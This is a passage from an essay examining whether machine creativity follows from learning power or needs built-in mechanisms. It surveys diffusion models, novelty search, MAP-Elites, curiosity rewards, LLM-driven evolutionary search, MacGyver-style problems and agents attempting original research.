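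Some of the problems were very specific or contradicted what experts believed, so some mathematicians suspect that the model also chose them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model formulated problems, which Newell, Shaw and Simon regarded as a mark of creative thinking.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the results page for the Erdős test, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. On 26 October OpenAI also announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science, and a proof that the equations of Yang-Mills theory in physics have a sound mathematical basis. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining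 the disproof, which has a public Lean proof, but say their involvement does not certify it. OpenAI has so far shown the 1,147-page Yang-Mills proof only to a small committee of physicists.

Even a proof written in Lean still needs some checking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes how Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns fluid motion. The Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution.

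Even if many of the unchecked manuscripts turn out to be wrong, the change since October 2025 is very large, and it supports the measure view's prediction better than any result from the creativity tests. However, it supports only the claim that creativity rises with capability. OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from what the models learned and how much came from the computation they used or any special search procedure around them.

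### Why image generators make new images

*An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, 2025) seems to show that better learning can make an image generator less creative. A *diffusion model* learns by restoring images that its developers have damaged with random noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time until a picture remains.

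Consider a learner that does this training task perfectly. Given a noisy image $y$, it should output the average of all the training images $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ that might lie beneath the noise, weighted by how probable each one is:

$$D(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. While there is a lot of noise, many training images are plausible and the average is a blur. As $\sigma$ falls, the weight of the closest training image approaches 1 and the others vanish. The perfect learner therefore always ends by reproducing an image from its training set.

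Real diffusion models usually produce new images, so something must stop them from learning perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli identify two constraints in convolutional networks, a common type. The first is *locality*, which means the network works out each part of the picture from a small patch around it. The second is *equivariance*, which means the network applies the same rule everywhere, so something it learned from the corner of one image can appear in the middle of another.

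To see what locality does, suppose there are only two training images, each with two pixels. One image is all black (0) and the other is all white (1). Halfway through the process, the noisy image's left pixel has a brightness of 0.9, its right pixel has a brightness of 0.2, and $\sigma$ is 0.3.

| Learner | Left pixel | Right pixel | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the whole image | 0.75 | 0.75 | White and white, a copy |
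| Sees one pixel at a time | 0.99 | 0.03 | White and black, a new image |

The perfect learner has learned that the two pixels always match, so it moves both towards white. The local learner can't detect the mismatch. With 100 pixels, it could make $2^{100}$ different images from two examples, though nearly all of them would be meaningless speckle. Real networks process overlapping patches, and neighbouring patches have to be consistent, so the networks produce new mosaics of familiar pieces.

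Kamb and Ganguli turned this account into equations that predict a trained network's output from its training images and the starting noise. For simple convolutional networks, the predictions explained about 90% or more of the variation in a typical image. For networks that also use *attention*, which lets distant parts of the picture influence each other, the figure was about 77%. The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw hands with too many fingers: the part of the network that draws one finger has no information about how many others there are.

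This would refute the measure view if learning power meant fitting the training data as closely as possible. But learning is usually tested on unseen cases, and the perfect learner does badly on those. Given a noisy photograph from outside its training set, it would produce one of its stored pictures, while the constrained network would restore the photograph much better. By this standard, the constraints that make the network more original also make it a better learner.

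An experiment reported in 2023 by Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues supports this reading. They trained two networks on sets of face photographs that had no images in common. With small sets, each network reproduced its own training images. With about 100,000 photographs each, the two networks produced almost the same new face from the same starting noise. The networks must have learned something general about faces, and the new images came from that knowledge rather than from a failure to fit the data.

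Still, the theory makes it harder to use novelty as a measure of learning. A network that uses smaller patches can make more new images, but fewer of them make sense. The patches play the same role as the letter fragments in Duch's word-inventing program. Counting new images is therefore a poor way to measure how much a network has learned unless someone also judges whether the images are good.

The view that creativity is a cognitive function also gains little support. Designers build locality and equivariance into the network to make learning from images efficient. Without these constraints or some other limit, the network would only copy, but the same constraints also operate when it restores a photograph without creating anything.

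### A network that needs learning to create

A diffusion model learns from a set of finished works, so copying them counts as success. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese, 2025) studies a system that learns from its own attempts instead, and so has nothing to copy. The system is based on a simple network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982.

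A Hopfield network consists of nodes that are each in one of two states, $+1$ or $-1$. Every pair of nodes $i$ and $j$ has a connection of strength $w_{ij}$, and the whole network has an *energy*,

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j,$$

if we leave out any input from outside. When a connection has a strength of 1, matching states lower the energy by 1 and opposite states raise it by 1. The nodes change one at a time in ways that never raise the energy, so the network settles like a ball rolling into a valley.

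Researchers can use the connections to represent the constraints of a problem, such as finding a short route through several cities. A low energy then means a good solution. The difficulty is that the landscape has many valleys, and the ball usually stops in a shallow one near where it started. The version that Weber and colleagues study deals with this by learning:

1. The network starts in a random state and settles into a valley.
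2. It strengthens connections between nodes whose states match and weakens those between nodes whose states differ, which makes that valley deeper and wider.
3. It starts again from another random state and repeats the process many times.
4. Valleys merge as the landscape changes, until the network ends in the same one wherever it starts.

The network most strongly reinforces arrangements that many local minima share, so it can combine partial solutions from different attempts. Weber and colleagues argue that this meets the conditions for a creative process. They report that the network needs learning to find creative outcomes more often than chance. Without learning, each attempt is a new random start that doesn't build on earlier ones.

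This is closer to what Thórisson and Helgasson had in mind than a comparison between commercial models, because the researchers can switch learning on and off while keeping everything else the same. It is also a very small case, in which a formula defines what counts as a good solution. Even here, more learning is not always better. Depending on the problem and the learning rate, the last remaining valley may not be the deepest one in the original landscape, so a network that learns too fast can end up with a mediocre solution.

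## What an explicit search for novelty adds

Thórisson and Helgasson doubted that pursuing creativity for its own sake would be fruitful. Researchers can test this by giving the same learner the same problem with and without a component that rewards or preserves novelty. If the learner finds good solutions only with the component, designers have a reason to build it in, whatever they call it.

### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

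Most search methods keep the candidates that come closest to the goal, vary them and test the results. This fails on *deceptive* problems, where the first steps towards a solution look like steps away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a woven finger trap, which grips harder when its wearer pulls. The wearer has to push both fingers further in first to get them out, and a reward for pulling them apart would discourage that.

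Novelty search replaces the reward for progress with the sparseness score, which is high when few earlier behaviours were similar. It works as follows:

1. Test every candidate in a population and record its behaviour in a form that the designers have chosen, such as where a robot stopped.
2. Give each behaviour its sparseness score, using both the current population and an archive of past behaviours as the record.
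3. Add a behaviour to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Breed new candidates from the highest scorers, with small random changes, and repeat.

None of these steps refers to the goal. The experimenters check separately whether a candidate has solved the problem and stop the search when one has. The archive makes it harder for the population to earn rewards by returning to places it has already visited.

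Lehman and Stanley tried this with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed roughly where the goal was. A small neural network turned these readings into movement. They evolved the networks with NEAT, a method that starts with simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. They compared three conditions that differed only in how robots were scored. The first rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, the second rewarded them for ending far from where other robots had ended, and the third assigned scores at random. The table shows how many of 40 runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

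| What earned a high score | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Ending close to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Ending somewhere new | 40 | 39 |
| Chance | 21 | 4 |

In the medium maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked but took about three times as many tests as rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, rewarding progress did no better than chance, because dead ends led towards the goal and the only real route first led away from it. Suppose one robot stops in a dead end 20 metres from the goal, and another stops 90 metres away, at the start of the right route. Rewarding progress favours the first robot because it is closer, even though a wall stops its descendants from getting any closer. Under novelty search, many robots soon end up in the dead end, so stopping there earns very little, and the robot on the right route is favoured as a parent instead.

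The advantage extends beyond one maze. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved two harder mazes in 85 and 48 of 100 runs, while rewarding progress never solved either. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Those evolved for novelty walked 4.0 metres on average before they fell or ran out of time, compared with 2.9 metres for those evolved to walk far. Early walkers all fall over, so a reward for distance favours the one that falls furthest forward, even though falling forward is a poor starting point for learning to walk.

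Lehman and Stanley changed only the reward, and the same learner went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. This is fairly direct evidence against the 2012 advice.

### When novelty alone fails

The result depends on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for a search that rewarded progress, a difference small enough to be chance. In the open maze, a robot could keep earning rewards by stopping at slightly different points on the empty ground outside, without learning anything about the maze.

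Mouret and Clune (2015) note more generally in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. According to *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), it can also do badly when the description of behaviour includes features unrelated to the task. For example, if the exploration robot's designers included its camera angle in that description, the robot could produce novel behaviour just by turning its camera.

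But novelty search can still work when the space of possible behaviours is very large. Lehman and Stanley repeated the hard maze experiment, recording the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once at the end. This described each behaviour with 400 numbers, yet novelty search did about as well as before. They think this is partly because NEAT tries simple networks first, and a robot needs a complicated network to wander aimlessly in endlessly varied ways.

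A poor description of a robot can harm the search more than a long one. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs when each robot was described only by its distance from the goal. Two robots at the same distance counted as identical even if one was stuck in a dead end and the other was well along the right route, so the search could overlook the one on the right route.

Some of the success is therefore due to the people who chose the description. In a maze, where a robot stops is almost all that matters for the task. In the Amazon, the exploration robot would have to find out for itself which differences are worth pursuing, and it would need to learn a good deal about the place first.

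### Keeping the best of each kind

Jeff Clune argues in *AI-GAs* (2019) that rewarding novelty alone is unlikely to reproduce the explosion of complexity in natural evolution, and that combining novelty with performance works better. Quality-diversity search combines the two by looking for many different solutions, each good of its kind.

The best-known method is MAP-Elites. The designers choose a measure of performance and a few features they find interesting, then divide the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid of cells. The algorithm fills some cells with random solutions. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a modified copy of the solution in it, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the solution already there. Otherwise the algorithm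 discards the copy.

Suppose the exploration robot's designers sort its ways of moving by how high the body rises. Rolling keeps the body low and reaches 1 metre per second, while hopping lifts it high but reaches only 0.2. A search for speed alone would drop hopping. MAP-Elites keeps it as the fastest high movement found so far, and replaces it only when it finds a faster one, such as a hop at 0.3 metres per second. It discards a roll at 0.9 metres per second, even though that is faster than either hop, because the cell for low movements already holds a faster roll. The slow hop may later help the robot get over a fallen tree.

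Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina, and sorted the networks into a grid by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It also found better single networks, although the ordinary algorithm selected only for performance. The ancestry of four good networks often passed through distant parts of the grid, so solutions of one kind had served as stepping stones to another. Mouret and Clune described their data as preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

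MAP-Elites has the two parts Duch asked for in 2012, biased variation and selection. Unlike novelty search, it does not reward solutions just for being different, but a new kind of solution still survives because it has no competition.

### Rewarding learning progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has been developing a different kind of reward since 1990. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes that an agent should store everything it observes, keep trying to compress this history, and earn a reward whenever it learns to compress the history better. Compression works by finding regularities. Newton's law of gravity, for example, lets an agent record the motion of many falling apples in little space.

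If $h$ is the agent's history, and $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ give the number of bits it needs to encode that history before and after a step of learning, the reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r = L_{\text{old}}(h) - L_{\text{new}}(h).$$

Suppose the exploration robot takes 1,000 readings from a light sensor, each either light or dark. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the robot watches | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
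|---|---|---|---|
| A dark cave it already knows | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Random flicker | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A light that flashes at every third reading | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
| The same light, once the robot knows the pattern | 30 | 30 | 0 |

An agent that seeks this reward gets none from the cave, which it has already learned, or from the flicker, which has no pattern to learn. It should get bored with both and look for regularities that it doesn't know yet but can find. Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors instead. A year later, he pointed out that an agent can always get large errors from noise, so it may keep watching the flicker forever.

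The reward depends on what the agent can learn. A short program can produce the digits of pi, but a learner that only counts how often each digit occurs will find them as random as the flicker. A more powerful learner would be rewarded where the weaker one sees noise, which is close to what the measure view predicts.

In Schmidhuber's theory, the creativity of artists and scientists is a by-product of this drive, which leads them to make or seek out data with regularities that nobody had noticed. The theory fits neither of the two views neatly. The drive is explicit and a designer has to supply it, as the function view requires. But the creative results are emergent, and the drive rewards learning itself.

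Schmidhuber also explains why designers should build in the curiosity drive from the start. A learner with unlimited computation would discover the value of curiosity, if any, on its own, but one with limited computation and rare rewards might take far too long. He admits that this argument assumes a better explanation of the past can only help, and leaves out the possibility that curiosity harms the learner. The reward also does not depend on usefulness. A robot could collect a lot of reward by working out the pattern in a faulty sensor without producing anything creative in the strong sense.

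Perlovsky and Levine (2011), in *Drive for Creativity*, suggest that people have a related drive, the knowledge instinct, which is an urge to make mental representations fit the world. They think it becomes a drive for creativity at the level of abstract ideas, where it takes conscious effort. This is a hypothesis, and they describe its experimental tests as ongoing.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

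In 2025 Google DeepMind combined evolutionary search with language models in AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms. A person supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, a piece of code that scores any candidate. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks one or more programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model reads them and proposes a change to the code.
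3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the program is good enough, the system adds it to the database, where it can serve as a parent.

*EvoMaestro* (2026), which describes a later system, reports that all existing systems of this kind share essentially this loop. It also stresses that they differ from older evolutionary methods, which use random mutations. In these newer systems, the model reasons about the program before changing it, so what the model has learned heavily biases the variation.

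*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps its database varied by using separate "islands" of programs or a grid like that of MAP-Elites. The grid's features can be as simple as a program's length or complexity. The language model itself doesn't change, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the whole discovery happens without training the model on the problem. Researchers can therefore easily test what the search loop adds by removing it and leaving the model as it was.

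"AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery" (2025) compared the full system with a version that gave the model the same starting program every time. The full system did better on problems in both matrix multiplication and sphere packing. However, the restricted version lacked both the chance to build on earlier results and the variety of programs to build on, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

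*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) comes closer to separating them. It compares three ways of choosing a parent program for the problem of packing circles into a square. Sampling from the whole history, with better odds for better programs, kept producing improvements. Always starting from the original program did worse than sampling in the long run, and was perhaps the worst of the three. Always building on the best program so far brought quick improvement at first and then got stuck. This last method could also build on earlier results, so its problem was a lack of variety.

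*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports similar tests with an open-source system. With 32 circles, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, a naive version did too, but it needed more than twice as many evaluations, so the evolutionary components saved time there but found nothing the model would have missed without them. The gains are also tiny. CodeEvolve's best total for 32 circles was 2.93956, about 0.06% above AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. Careful fine-tuning can be enough to break a record, so a higher score doesn't show that the packing was non-obvious.

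Other results count against the need for variety. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten new records for $28 with a single script that keeps only the best program so far and has no database or islands. Its starting program already searched from many random arrangements of circles, though, so the program itself may have supplied some of the variety. *TurboEvolve* (2026) warns that results in this field vary so much from run to run that it is expensive to check whether an improvement is real, so a single comparison of this kind is weak evidence for or against variety.

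Knowledge also matters. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tests its evolutionary loop with and without the ability to look up research. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, the loop alone raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797, and the loop with research raised it to 0.815. A varied population is of limited use if the model has nothing new to add to it. Starting from a very strong program can also do harm. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the model may then make only small adjustments to it.

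### Rewarding diversity during training

AlphaEvolve adds variety through a search process outside the model, which is already trained. Some researchers have instead tried to train models to produce more varied outputs, partly to undo the loss of variety that ordinary post-training causes.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Tianjian Li and colleagues had a model write several answers to each request during reinforcement learning. They used a classifier to identify answers that meant the same thing, then multiplied each answer's quality reward by a measure of how much it differed from the others.

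Suppose a model writes eight metaphors for time. Six compare it to a river, each with a quality of 0.8, one compares it to a weaver, with a quality of 0.75, and one is gibberish, with a quality of 0. Each river metaphor differs from two of the other seven answers, so it gets 0.8 × 2/7, or about 0.23. The weaver metaphor differs from all seven and gets 0.75. The gibberish also differs from all seven, but it gets 0 because originality is multiplied by quality, as in Simonton's formula.

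Li and colleagues found that models trained this way gave more varied and better answers than models trained for quality alone, both in creative writing and in following instructions. They also did better on competition mathematics, whether they had one attempt or many. The mathematics result is more informative because a program can check the answers, and because training for correctness alone had seemed to narrow the range of problems that models could solve.

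In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), John Joon Young Chung and colleagues gave more weight in training to stories that differed from others on the same prompt. Their model, small by current standards, wrote stories about as varied as a collection by human authors and about as good as those from the best models they compared it with.

Both methods reward an answer for differing from other answers to the same request, not for being new to the model or to the world, so eight different clichés would score well. The methods do show that variety need not reduce quality and can even improve it, probably because a model that tries more approaches during training finds more that work.

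### The reply that this is only good learning

A defender of the measure view can accept all these results by counting good exploration as part of learning power, as with the cautious and exploratory robots. On this view, NEAT with a reward for novelty is a more powerful learner than NEAT with a reward for progress, and its solutions to the maze are a sign of that power. The same reply covers AlphaEvolve, whose language model learns nothing from the search. The system as a whole accumulates programs and improves with experience, which is learning by the 2012 standard.

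The reply is reasonable, but if every component that helps a system find new solutions counts as learning power, no experiment could ever show that creativity needs something more. Accepting the reply also leaves little of the practical advice, since Lehman and Stanley rewarded new behaviour for its own sake and got fruitful results. The defender could answer that they aimed only at creativity in the weak sense, and that the walls of the maze and the experimenters' check on the goal supplied what that sense leaves out. That is true, and the unenclosed maze shows how much the walls matter. But this is a reason for designers to take some care when they aim at novelty, not a reason to avoid aiming at it.

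The remaining dispute is whether designers have to supply the component or a good learner would come up with it. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that partly realises the second possibility. In EvoX, a language model writes the search strategy as code that selects which program to modify and whether to ask for a small refinement or a change of structure. The system scores each strategy by how much it improves the best solution. ShinkaEvolve is a smaller example. It can use several language models, and it did better when it learned which of them were helping than when it chose among them at random.

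EvoX's designers still gave it the two options, "refine" and "diverge", and told the model what a search strategy consists of. A better test would give a system only a score and a limited budget, on deceptive problems, and check whether it began to keep poor but unusual solutions for later use. If capable learners did this reliably, a novelty component would be a shortcut that designers could eventually drop. If they kept getting stuck at the same points, Duch would have a good case for building one in.

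## Whether autonomy requires creativity

Duch wanted cognitive architectures to include creative mechanisms because he thought autonomous machines would need them. He did not set out a formal argument in the exchange that Duch and colleagues edited, but his comment contains these steps:

1. An autonomous system continuously faces problems that call for new sequences of movements, actions and thoughts.
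2. Producing such sequences is creative.
3. Autonomy therefore requires creativity.
4. Designers who want autonomous machines should build the mechanisms of creativity into their architectures.

### Where the meaning of "creative" shifts

If Duch is right about the problems, autonomy requires creativity in the weak sense. His examples of everyday creativity include understanding a programming language and other people's intentions. A walking robot also produces a new sequence of movements when it places its feet in an order it has never used before to suit a new pattern of stones.

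But a designer can build a robot that steps over stones without a theory of imagination. The mechanisms Duch recommends generate unusual combinations of ideas and select the promising ones, which helps mainly when a system's existing skills offer no solution. His recommendation therefore relies on the strong sense. In that sense, his opening premise is that autonomous systems continuously face problems with no obvious solution, which is much less plausible. A robot crossing the Sahara, for example, would find most dunes similar to those it had already crossed.

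Thórisson and Helgasson gave no evidence for their reply that autonomy requires only weak creativity, but another commentator, Antonio Chella, described a robot that supports their claim. Josh Bongard and colleagues built the starfish-shaped robot in 2006. It makes random movements, records what happens and uses the results to build a model of its own body. If it loses part of a leg, it updates the model and finds another way to walk. The new gait is different and it works, but an engineer who knew about the damage would expect some kind of limp. The robot therefore needs little more than weak creativity to cope with an event that nobody planned for.

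Duch could answer that problems without obvious solutions don't have to be common. Suppose that one difficulty in a hundred is of this kind. A robot then has an 82% chance of meeting none of them in 20 difficulties ($0.99^{20}$), but only a 13% chance in 200, so on a long mission a machine without strong creativity will probably reach a problem it can't solve. This may not end the mission, because the robot can often turn back or take a different route. Duch's argument depends on problems that are both unavoidable and without an obvious solution, and nobody has counted how often real environments produce them.

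### What greater autonomy takes

The reply is also hard to reconcile with Thórisson and Helgasson's own account, in which autonomy comes in degrees. They consider one system more autonomous than another if it performs more tasks of higher complexity, operates in more complex environments and, in particular, is better at improving its performance, adapting to changes and reacting to its surroundings. Most of this requires learning power. If creativity measures learning power, as they claim, then highly autonomous systems should be highly creative, and a system that never finds a non-obvious solution is unlikely to be highly autonomous.

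They could accept this and still deny that autonomy depends on strong creativity. A powerful engine gives off a lot of heat, but adding a heater wouldn't make it more powerful. Strong creativity might accompany high autonomy in the same way, because both result from good learning. Their claim about the low end would then describe what a system needs to have any autonomy at all.

We can test whether autonomy requires creativity by imagining a robot that can still learn but cannot act creatively. Suppose the exploration robot's designers install a filter that blocks every action they would not have predicted. The robot learns as well as before. When its wheel gets stuck and the usual manoeuvres fail, it works out that it could use its sensor mast as a lever, but the filter blocks the movement and the robot stays stuck. The filter makes the robot less able to manage alone, which would not happen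 if creativity were only a by-product of learning, as heat is of an engine. Its autonomy in that situation depends on a creative solution as well as on the learning behind it.

Thórisson and Helgasson could give up the claim about the low end without losing much, since they could still say that good learning provides the creativity. Without that claim, Duch would need a separate argument for building in the mechanisms of creativity.

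Designers can also replace some creativity with knowledge. If they tell the robot before launch that its mast can serve as a lever, it doesn't need to invent that use itself. This works only for difficulties the designers can foresee, and autonomous machines are meant to handle the ones they can't.

### Autonomy from whom, and in what respect

According to Castelfranchi, an agent is autonomous from something and with respect to something, such as resources or permission to act. How much creativity autonomy requires depends on both.

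Some kinds of autonomy require no creativity. Ecobot, another of Chella's examples, is a robot that refuels itself by finding insects and converting them into energy. Engineers designed this process, so the robot can get energy without people's help and without inventing anything. Autonomy in the sense of permission requires even less of the system. A bank can let a program make payments without approval by changing a setting.

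Castelfranchi also describes autonomy in believing. An agent with this autonomy has independent sources of information and forms its beliefs from evidence, so it can resist false claims. This takes judgement, but an agent with good judgement may reach entirely conventional conclusions.

Strong creativity matters most for autonomy over means, the freedom to work out how to achieve a goal. How much creativity an agent needs also depends on whether it can get help. When carbon dioxide built up in the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, the crew and ground control had to adapt canisters that did not fit the system they were needed for. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) recounts that the solution included a plastic bag, the cover of a flight manual, a sock and a lot of duct tape. The astronauts had ground control's help in devising it, but a robot facing a similar problem on the ocean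 floor without a communication link would have nobody to ask, so it would need to be more creative.

Autonomy can also concern goals. For Castelfranchi, this means that an agent follows its own motives instead of executing orders. Thórisson and Helgasson told him that one kind of autonomy they had in mind might correspond to this. They later explained that even a fully autonomous system could accept goals from others if it decided each time whether to do so. Refusing a goal requires preferences but no invention. For example, a cat that ignores its owner's call is pursuing its own goals without being creative.

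Making new goals is creative in the weak sense, but the strong sense is difficult to apply to final goals. A solution is effective if it achieves some goal, and a final goal does not serve a further one. A sub-goal does serve a further goal, so it can be a non-obvious way to achieve it.

The exploration robot in Thórisson and Helgasson's example mainly needs autonomy over means and has nobody to help it, so its need for strong creativity is unusually great.

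### Problems beyond an agent's present knowledge

The title of Sarathy and Scheutz's paper refers to a 1980s television series about a secret agent who escapes from danger using paper clips, rubber bands and other ordinary objects. They wanted a test of machine intelligence that measured this resourcefulness, which they thought space-exploration and rescue robots would need to become autonomous.

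Their definition compares what an agent could do with what it knows. An agent's *world* includes everything that its sensors and actuators would allow it to perceive and do. Its *subdomain* is the part of that world it is aware of. In a *MacGyver problem*, the agent can reach its goal in its world but not within its subdomain. In simplified notation, let $G$ be the situations in which the goal holds, $R_{\text{known}}$ the situations the agent can reach with the actions and facts it knows, and $R_{\text{world}}$ those it could reach if it knew everything its body can do. Then

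$$G \cap R_{\text{known}} = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad G \cap R_{\text{world}} \neq \varnothing.$$

A solution exists, but no plan the agent can currently make will work. The agent must first extend its subdomain by exploring, observing, examining itself or taking advice. Once it has the missing fact or action, it can use ordinary planning to solve the problem.

Sarathy and Scheutz prove that a program can always determine whether a problem is a MacGyver problem, because the number of possible situations is finite. But the memory this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so the check is impractical in general. A stuck robot usually can't tell whether it has overlooked an ordinary plan, needs a new idea or is attempting the impossible, so it has to decide when to abandon a familiar approach without proof that it should.

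### A robot without a screwdriver

In one example, a robot has to tighten a screw that holds two blocks together. It has a three-step plan: select a tool designed for screws, engage it with the screw and turn. The screwdriver is missing. The robot has pliers, a hammer, a towel, a coin, a mug and some duct tape, but it does not classify any of them as tools for screws, so it cannot carry out the plan.

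To find one, the robot has to loosen its rules. It might extend its rule about engaging a tool with a screw to any object, including the coin. If the screw sits in a deep recess, the coin would fit the slot but can't reach it. The robot also knows that pliers can grip fasteners. If it loosens that rule too, it can use the pliers to hold the coin in the slot.

| Object | Robot classes it as a screw tool | Fits the slot | Reaches the recess |
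|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver (missing) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pliers | No | No | Yes |
| Coin | No | Yes | No |
| Coin held in pliers | No | Yes | Yes |

Loosening rules is not enough by itself, because the number of candidates grows quickly. If the robot considers six objects singly and in pairs, it has only 21 candidates. With 30 objects and combinations of up to three, it has 4,525, not counting the different ways to hold each one. To choose sensibly, it has to know that a screwdriver works because it has a thin, stiff edge at the end of a long handle. A robot that knows this will try the coin, which also has a thin, stiff edge, long before the towel.

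Prior knowledge can also remove the problem. If the robot's original rule had allowed it to turn a screw with anything thin, stiff and wide enough, it would have worked out by ordinary planning that it could use the coin. Whether a task is a MacGyver problem therefore depends on what the robot already knows. A good learner with general concepts should face fewer of these problems, so the number it solves is a poor measure of its learning power.

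Taking advice creates a different difficulty. If someone tells a robot to use the coin, the robot extends its subdomain and solves the problem, but it shows neither creativity nor autonomy. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, by Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022), defines an agent's conceptual space as the situations and actions it can represent. It defines creative problem solving as the process by which an agent manipulates that space to discover new concepts that let it achieve a goal it could not achieve before. This definition seems to exclude the robot that was told to use the coin.

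Gizzi and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must leave a room with the lights off. The lights stay off only while something presses a switch, and the robot knows only how to move around and push a box onto an empty square. It succeeds if it discovers that it can push the box onto the switch. It could discover this by pushing the box around until the box happened to land there, but they note that such exploration can take far too much computation when there are many possible situations.

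Neither definition requires a particular mechanism, so both are compatible with the function view and the measure view. They also describe a level of creativity that the 2012 reply omits. Using a coin as a screwdriver is more than weak creativity, because the action has to work where every known plan fails. It falls short of strong creativity by the patent test, because a competent mechanic would think of it at once. Gizzi and colleagues write that the growth of autonomous systems requires AI to deal with uncertainty through creativity. Their example suggests that much of this creativity need only produce actions that are new to the machine.

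### Makeshift tools in practice

Language models are trained on text about coins and screws, so proposing a substitute may be easier for them than judging whether it would work. Yufei Tian and colleagues tested this in 2024 with MacGyver, a collection of more than 1,600 written problems. The models attempted a wider range of problems than people did but often proposed physically impossible actions. People did well with familiar situations and struggled when they lacked specialised knowledge.

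*CreativityBench* (2026) uses 100 of these tasks to compare asking a model directly with guiding it step by step through the possible uses of each object. It scores creativity separately from five other qualities, including whether the solution achieves the goal and whether someone could physically carry it out. This matters because a robot can succeed without being creative, for example by finding a spare screwdriver in a drawer. Researchers could use scores like these to count how many successful solutions were also non-obvious, which is close to the figure that Duch's argument lacks.

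*VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that invents tools instead of finding new uses for existing ones. Given a task beyond the robot's abilities, a model that handles images and text proposes a tool and a way to use it. An evolutionary search then improves the tool's shape and the robot's movements in simulation, and the robot uses the tool to perform the task. This increases the robot's abilities more than its independence, because somebody else sets the task and the system needs a simulation to test its designs.

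### Agents that attempt original research

Research is a harder test of autonomy over means, since nobody can list the necessary steps beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the findings. The researchers then asked original authors from each paper to review what the agents wrote.

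One question was whether developers can break a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, web access and separate computing power for experiments.

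The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

| Criterion | Personas | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
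| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Neither paper scored lowest on originality. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents' problems began when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on weak evidence. It still had 110 hours before the original deadline. Instead of looking for a seventh approach, it argued that no alarm of the required kind could exist, which one reviewer called "proof by example".

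Both agents could ask a copy of the model to review their drafts, and the copy never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

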